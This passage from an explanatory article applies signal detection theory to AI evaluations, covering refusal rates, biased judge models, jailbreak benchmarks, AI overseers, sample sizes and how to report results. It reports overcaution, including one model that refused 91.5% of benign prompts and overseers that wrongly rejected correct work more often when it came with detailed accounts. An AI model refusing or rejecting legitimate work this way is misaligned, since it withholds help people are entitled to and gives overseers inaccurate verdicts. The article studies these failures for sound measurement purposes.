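observed = true × H + (1 − true) × FA

### One model, four judges

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. A judge correctly labels 95% of its refusals but mislabels 20% of its non-refusals as refusals. The reported refusal rate is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%, for harmful requests and 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 23.8%, for harmless ones. These rates give a d' of 1.86 and a c of −0.22, so the model looks much less discriminating and too ready to refuse. The rate for harmless requests changes most because nearly all replies to them are non-refusals, which this judge often mislabels.

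*A Blind Spot in Alignment* compared three real judges on the same 200 replies, treating the consensus of two human annotators as correct. The judges were a search for phrases such as "I cannot", GPT-4o, and a small model that the makers of the SORRY-Bench refusal test had trained as a judge. The table shows the result each judge would give for the imaginary model.

| Judge | H | FA | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
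|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true rates) | – | – | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Judge in the example | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 23.8% | 1.86 | −0.22 |
| Phrase search | 56.4% | 3.8% | 51.1% | 6.4% | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 1.9% | 80.7% | 6.3% | 2.40 | 0.33 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 92.6% | 12.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% | 2.00 | −0.02 |

The same model appears biased against refusing when the phrase search scores its responses, but neutral when the SORRY-Bench judge does. The researchers chose the SORRY-Bench judge for their study because GPT-4o would have cost too much.

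The reported rates always lie between the judge's FA and H, so the measured d' can never exceed the judge's own. In the worked example, even a model that never made a mistake would score 2.49, the judge's d'. Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is multiplied by H − FA, which lowers it here from 0.85 to 0.64. A judge with the same error rates for every model therefore keeps models in the right order by J, but it can reverse their order by d'. A model that refused 60% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones would have a true d' of 3.34, higher than the first model's, but its measured d' with this judge would be 1.22.

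### Recovering the true rates

If people label a sample of the replies, a tester can estimate H and FA and turn the formula round:

true = (observed − FA) / (H − FA)

In the example, this gives (87.5 − 20)/75, or 90%, and (23.75 − 20)/75, or 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimates of H and FA.

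That interval can be wide. Suppose people label 100 refusals and 100 non-refusals, and the judge labels an unlimited number of replies. By the same variance formula, the corrected refusal rate is 90% give or take 5 points for harmful requests, and 5% give or take 10 points for harmless ones. Labelling more non-refusals and fewer refusals would narrow the interval for harmless requests, since almost all of the uncertainty there comes from FA.

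But the tester could ignore the judge and have people read 100 random replies to each kind of request. The estimates would then be 90%, give or take 6 points, and 5%, give or take 4, which is better overall for the same amount of human work. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge is more precise than human reading alone. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of reply must be right more than about 85% of the time, and more often still when the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

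### When the correction fails

The formula divides by H − FA, so errors in the inputs affect the result more as the judge gets closer to guessing. The formula is also only valid if H and FA are the same in the labelled sample and in the test.

That second assumption clearly failed in a large jailbreak test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight models. On replies that people had labelled, the automated evaluator missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it should have flagged 37.9% of replies even if every one had been safe, so the correction turns 18.65% into an impossible rate of −42%.

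The evaluator must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the labelled sample, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the evaluator stable enough for ranking models. They also say that replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge than those to ordinary prompts. If false alarms are more common on jailbreak replies, some of the 7.57-point rise comes from the evaluator rather than the models.

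The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is biased toward judging that jailbreaks failed. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Error rates can also differ between topics. The evaluator missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model that was equally vulnerable in both would probably look safer in biology.

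Judge bias is especially likely to distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that each give in to half of all attacks, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The first system appears to give in 46% of the time and the second 60%, because the judge has an H of 76% and an FA of 16% on the first system's replies, but an H of 90% and an FA of 30% on the second's. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

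When a judge's error rates differ between two models, correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates can increase the error in the comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate (H − FA) was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the shared correction nearly tripled the raw gap by dividing it by about 0.38. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false result, but the confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

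Fiedler gets better results from a method called PPI++:

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the test − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. On the biology questions it got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, at 14.9 points. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can be biased if the share of positive cases differs between the labelled sample and the test. A tester can avoid this by drawing the labelled sample at random from the replies being scored, separately for each model and each kind of request.

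Changing the judge's prompt can also invalidate the error rates. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies signal detection theory to language models' judgements and reports that changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d' by only 0.16. If c rose by 0.78 for the judge in the worked example and d' stayed the same, H would drop from 95% to 81% and FA from 20% to 5%. The tested model's reported refusal rates would fall to 73% and 9%, even though its behaviour had not changed.

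Even correctly measured error rates may not hold for new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, after checking a GPT-5.4 judge on 164 labelled pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and the paper acknowledges the untested assumption that the judge's error rates would be the same for such pairs.

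Some apparent errors are disagreements about definitions, which no formula can correct. The judge in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) matched the majority of three annotators on 89.5% of replies. It counted clarifying questions and partial help as refusals, while the annotators were divided on these. Gupta and Tanwisuth count clarifying questions as non-refusals.

False alarms also accumulate when an attack gets many attempts, just as they do when a guard model checks a reply after every sentence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

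### Judges that accept too readily

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call a judge's tendency to approve whatever it is shown "agreeableness bias". In *Beyond Consensus*, they asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true-positive rate) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true-negative rate).

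Of all the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). The table compares it with a judge that accepts exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejects exactly 25% of invalid feedback. "Valid" is the positive answer, so a negative c means the judge leans towards accepting feedback.

| Judge | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
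|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 96% | 75% | 91% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 82% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 0 | – |

Gemini was no better than the typical judge at telling valid feedback from invalid. Its stricter threshold lowered its accuracy because almost all the feedback was valid. The typical judge would mark 94% of the feedback as valid, close to the true 92.5%, while Gemini would mark 81%. But if only half of a model's feedback were valid, the typical judge would still mark 86% as valid, so a judge that accepts too much can look reliable until it is used to evaluate a bad model.

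Adding more judges did not help much, because they tended to miss the same mistakes. All 14 judges accepted about a quarter of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of it. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, giving a d' of 1.20, only slightly above the typical judge's.

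Their best method fits the formula for observed rates to every pairing of judge and writer at once, using the human labels to estimate each judge's H and FA. With labels for five models, the largest error in estimating the sixth model's share of valid feedback averaged 1.2 points. Like the simpler correction, this method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades.

A biased judge can still be useful if its errors run mostly in one direction, because researchers can rely on the answer it rarely gets wrong. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studied models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules. Its AI judge answered "yes" too often when asked whether a reply engaged with the user's reasons and whether the request was harmful. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its "no" answers to the first question and 100% to the second. Cases with two "no" answers are therefore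 credible, but the study probably undercounts them.

### Judges that reject good work

A judge can also be biased in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI overseer, which approves or rejects another model's work, becomes gullible when the work comes with an impressive account of how it was done. In each of 19 tasks, a user asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as price, food and service. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. When the recommendation broke a criterion, one of the excerpts always revealed it.

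Chen and colleagues presented the recommendation with no account, a four-step summary, a detailed check of each criterion, or a detailed check plus a claim to have re-examined the criterion that the wrong recommendation broke. They also varied whether each excerpt was labelled with the restaurant it described. Five overseers judged every version three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgements.

The overseers rejected almost all the wrong recommendations, 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. In 98.1% of these rejections, they correctly named the criterion that the recommendation had broken. But three of the five overseers rejected many more correct recommendations as the account became more detailed. The table shows these false alarms with no account and with the most detailed one.

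| Overseer | Unlabelled excerpts | Labelled excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | No clear trend |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | No clear trend |

Labelling the excerpts substantially reduced false alarms, but false alarms still rose with the detail of the account in the first three overseers. Without labels, the stated reason for about 60% of wrongful rejections was that the overseer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. That reason disappeared with labels. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the overseer treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it. These are the overseers' own explanations, which may not be the real causes. Length alone doesn't explain the increase with detail, since Qwen rejected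 slightly more correct work with the detailed account (98%) than with the longer one that added a false claim.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the criterion and left discrimination intact. The d' values can't establish that, because the hit rates are at the ceiling, as they were for the Claude Opus models in *RefusalBench*. For Qwen with unlabelled excerpts, the published values of c imply that it caught all 57 wrong recommendations both with no account and with the most elaborate one. The usual correction for perfect scores then gives a d' of 2.2 without an account and 0.7 with one, which looks like a large loss of discrimination. But if d' had stayed the same and only the threshold had dropped, Qwen would have missed about one wrong recommendation in 20,000, so it would almost certainly still have caught all 57.

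The averages across all five overseers have the same weakness. Their d' rises from 2.42 to 2.68, but the second value would be about 2.3 if the three repeats of each judgement counted as one. The overseers kept naming the correct violation, which is better evidence that they could still tell right from wrong. Harder errors that overseers sometimes miss would allow a proper test.

The rise in false alarms matters whichever explanation is right. With unlabelled excerpts, a detailed account cut missed errors from 1.4% to none, a difference of four trials, but raised wrongful rejections from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, assuming that half of the work is flawed. If only a tenth were flawed, it would have to be about 135 times as harmful. Sending uncertain verdicts to a person wouldn't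 fix the worst case, because Qwen was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

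## How many test items are needed, and what should be reported?

When Qwen caught all 57 wrong recommendations in Chen and colleagues' test, its hit rate was 100% and its z-score was infinite. Its d' therefore had no value until someone adjusted the counts. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one such adjustment, the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each of the four outcomes:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (positive cases + 1)

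FA = (false alarms + 0.5) / (negative cases + 1)

Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every result, extreme or not. The main alternative, which Stanislaw and Todorov call the most common remedy, changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated both and found the log-linear correction less biased. Its average estimate was always below the true d', while the alternative could err in either direction. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, prefer the alternative, partly because Hautus's simulations included observers who say "yes" to almost everything, which they consider unrealistic. This is quite realistic for AI systems, though. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused 91.5% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*.

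### What a perfect score is worth

The correction sets a maximum d', which increases with the number of test items. The last column gives the lower end of a 95% interval for the hit rate.

| Items of each kind, all answered correctly | d' | Hit rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.73 | 80% |
| 50 | 4.67 | 93% |
| 200 | 5.62 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 6.58 | 99.6% |

A model with a perfect score on 200 items of each kind has had more chances to fail than one with a perfect score on 15, but it has not shown better discrimination. Perfect scores are comparable only between tests of the same size, and even then they show only that the test was too easy to separate the models.

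The ceiling also distorts averages that fall below it. In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Jeff Miller (1996) calculated the average estimate for an unbiased observer with a true d' of 4, correcting only extreme rates. It was 3.48 with 16 trials of each kind, 4.12 with 128 and 4.02 with 1,024. He also simulated experiments that compared two groups of equal ability, one with 20 trials of each kind per person and the other with 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. Miller suggests 50 to 100 trials of each kind when d' is below 3, and up to 1,000 as it approaches 5. Those numbers are only enough to keep the choice of correction from mattering, and a precise estimate can take many more trials.

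Unequal numbers of positive and negative cases can also make a corrected d' misleading. A filter that flags everything in a test with 200 harmful and 50 harmless texts gets a corrected d' of 0.47, although it cannot discriminate between them. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers take d' to be 0 when the hit and false-alarm rates are both 1 or both 0.

### The margin of error

The variance of d' is approximately

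Var(d') = H(1 − H) / [n₁ × φ(z_H)²] + FA(1 − FA) / [n₂ × φ(z_FA)²]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, z_H and z_FA are the z-scores of the two rates, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, φ is 0.243 at both points. With 50 items of each kind, each term is 0.1344 / (50 × 0.0592), or 0.045. The variance is 0.091 and the standard error is its square root, 0.30. A 95% interval around the d' of 1.99 then runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. With 500 items of each kind the standard error is about 0.10 and the interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2. The standard error of the criterion, c, is half that of d'.

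The smaller group of cases limits precision. With 50 harmful requests, increasing the number of harmless ones to 5,000 lowers the standard error only from 0.30 to 0.21. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested proprietary models on 28 questions, eight of them harmful. At the same rates, the standard error for each model under a single prompt would be about 0.63. Extreme rates also reduce precision, because a hit rate of 98% adds nearly four times as much variance as one of 84%.

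The formula becomes unreliable for small tests and high scores. Suero and colleagues found that it can severely overestimate the variance when analysts use observed rates, as they must in practice. They recommend Jeff Miller's method, which calculates the variance from the exact probability of every possible count. Near the ceiling, however, an estimate can have a small variance and still be inaccurate. In Miller's tables, an observer with a true d' of 5 and 16 trials of each kind gets an average estimate of 3.66 with a standard deviation of only 0.15, so nearly every such test underestimates d' by about the same amount.

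A power analysis uses the formula before testing to find how many items a comparison needs. The table assumes two models with rates near 84% and 16%, each tested on its own set of items, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| True difference in d' | Items of each kind, per model |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 285 |
| 0.2 | 1,780 |

Giving both models the same items reduces the number of items needed, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If their answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves, and so does the number of items needed. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for all model evaluations. His worked example with a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.

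### Ten answers to one question

Testers often ask a model each question several times. Ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests make 500 answers, but they don't carry the information of 500 requests. If the model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same item. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 6.4 and the 500 answers are equivalent to about 78 independent ones. The standard error of d' in the earlier example is then 0.24, not 0.10. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in all 235 dual-use trials, but these cover only 47 prompts. Counting each prompt once gives a lower bound of 92.4% on its true refusal rate, compared with 98.4% if all 235 trials are treated as independent.

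Resampling by item, also called a cluster bootstrap, accounts for the repetition. The analyst draws 50 harmful requests at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, and does the same for the harmless ones. The analyst keeps all the answers to each request drawn, calculates d', repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. If the test consists of matched pairs, the analyst draws whole pairs.

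Extra answers per item reduce the noise in that item's refusal rate, but with diminishing returns. In an example by Evan Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, going from one answer to two cuts the variance of the average score by a third. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, while adding new items can keep reducing it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In the same example, a temperature of zero turns every probability into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions.

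Different items can also be near copies of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates variants from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%, still too low because ten templates give little information about how templates differ. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other questions brought coverage close to 95%. Many safety tests also fill templates with different substances, targets or names, so their reports should state how many templates were used.

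Item sampling matters only when the claim extends beyond the items tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim concerns only the 50 requests in the test, the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers, and running each request many times can remove nearly all of it. A claim about harmful requests in general needs the wider interval, which also accounts for the sampling of requests.

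### Pooling unlike cases

A single d' for a whole test can also be misleading when the items differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a d' of 3 on easy cases and 1 on hard ones, with no bias on either. Pooling equal numbers of both gives a d' of 1.77, which is below the average of 2. The same model would have a d' of 2.40 on a test with 80% easy cases and 1.29 on a test with 20%.

Pooling can even make a model appear to discriminate when it does not. In this invented example, a model refuses 90% of biology requests and 10% of cooking requests, whether or not they are harmful.

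| Topic | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| Cooking | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0 |
| Both | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 1.29 |

The model reacts only to the topic, but most of the harmful requests are about biology. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests in each topic, the pooled hit and false-alarm rates would both be 50%, and d' would be 0.

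Pooling models or prompts can lower the measured d' when their thresholds differ. The 19 models in *RefusalBench* have a pooled d' of 0.63 between benign and dual-use prompts, while Grok 4.20 alone has 2.75. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining data only from subjects with similar bias and sensitivity. Calculating d' for each group and averaging the results is usually better, provided each group is large enough to avoid the ceiling.

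For tests with many small groups, NIST suggests mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. A version for refusals could be

z(probability of refusal) = −k + d' × harmful + item effect

where "harmful" is 1 or 0 and k is the threshold. Without the item effect, this is the equal-variance model again. With it, d' is measured against the noise within an item, so it comes out larger than the ordinary d' and the two are not comparable.

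### A procedure for testing and reporting

General guidance now covers much of this. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement. It leaves refusal tests and other tests of how models tend to behave out of its scope, but most of its statistical advice applies to them too. Combined with signal detection theory, it suggests this order of work:

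1. Define the positive and negative cases, and decide how to count partial answers and clarifying questions before seeing any results. NAAIMES considers it best practice to write down and review the whole plan in advance.
2. Build matched controls from the same sources and at about the same difficulty. Use a power analysis to choose the number of items, and count the templates as well.
3. Fix the prompt and the threshold on separate data. NAAIMES calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Variants of one question must stay on the same side of the split. When Qiu split templates by difficulty level, most of the questions in the small pilot set also appeared in the held-out set in another version.
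4. Record a score for every case as well as a verdict, and keep the full logs. If the scores are ratings, an analyst can merge neighbouring levels to avoid rates of 0 or 1, as Hautus notes. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals and model comparisons directly from a table of results per item.
5. Report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with the counts behind them and an interval for each.
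6. Then report d' or AUC, and the criterion, with intervals that allow for repeated items. State which correction was used for extreme rates.

NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For a refusal test with 400 items, that split would leave only 40 to 60 items of each kind for the final result. A tester who has only one threshold to set would often do better keeping most items for the final measurement.

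The usual interval for a rate, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when p is 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found it generally too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 1 and keep a sensible width even when p is 0 or 1. The intervals for perfect scores in this section are Wilson intervals.

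For model A in the first section, an evaluator might report that the model refused 84 of 100 harmful requests (76% to 90%) and 16 of 100 harmless ones (10% to 24%), with a d' of 1.99 (1.6 to 2.4) and a c of 0 (−0.2 to 0.2).

### Which number answers which decision?

| Decision | Main figures | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which system discriminates better? | d' or AUC | The same items for both, and scores below the ceiling |
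| Where should the threshold go? | The ROC curve | The base rate and the cost of each error |
| Is the system fit to deploy? | Hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use | Cases that resemble real use |

If the evidence curves may differ in width, AUC or d_a is safer than d' for the first decision.

For deployment decisions, the unfavourable end of the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. A filter that misses none of 15 dangerous requests could still have a true miss rate of 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent dangerous requests without a miss.

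NAAIMES recommends averages to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. In a refusal test, the worst case might be the topic with the lowest hit rate, which an overall figure can hide. But the lowest hit rate among many small samples is often low by chance. If a model's true refusal rate for harmful requests is 95% in each of ten topics, and the test has 20 requests per topic, the chance that at least one topic will have a hit rate of 85% or less is 54%. A company that wants to act on the worst topic needs enough items in every topic, or a second test of that topic with new items.
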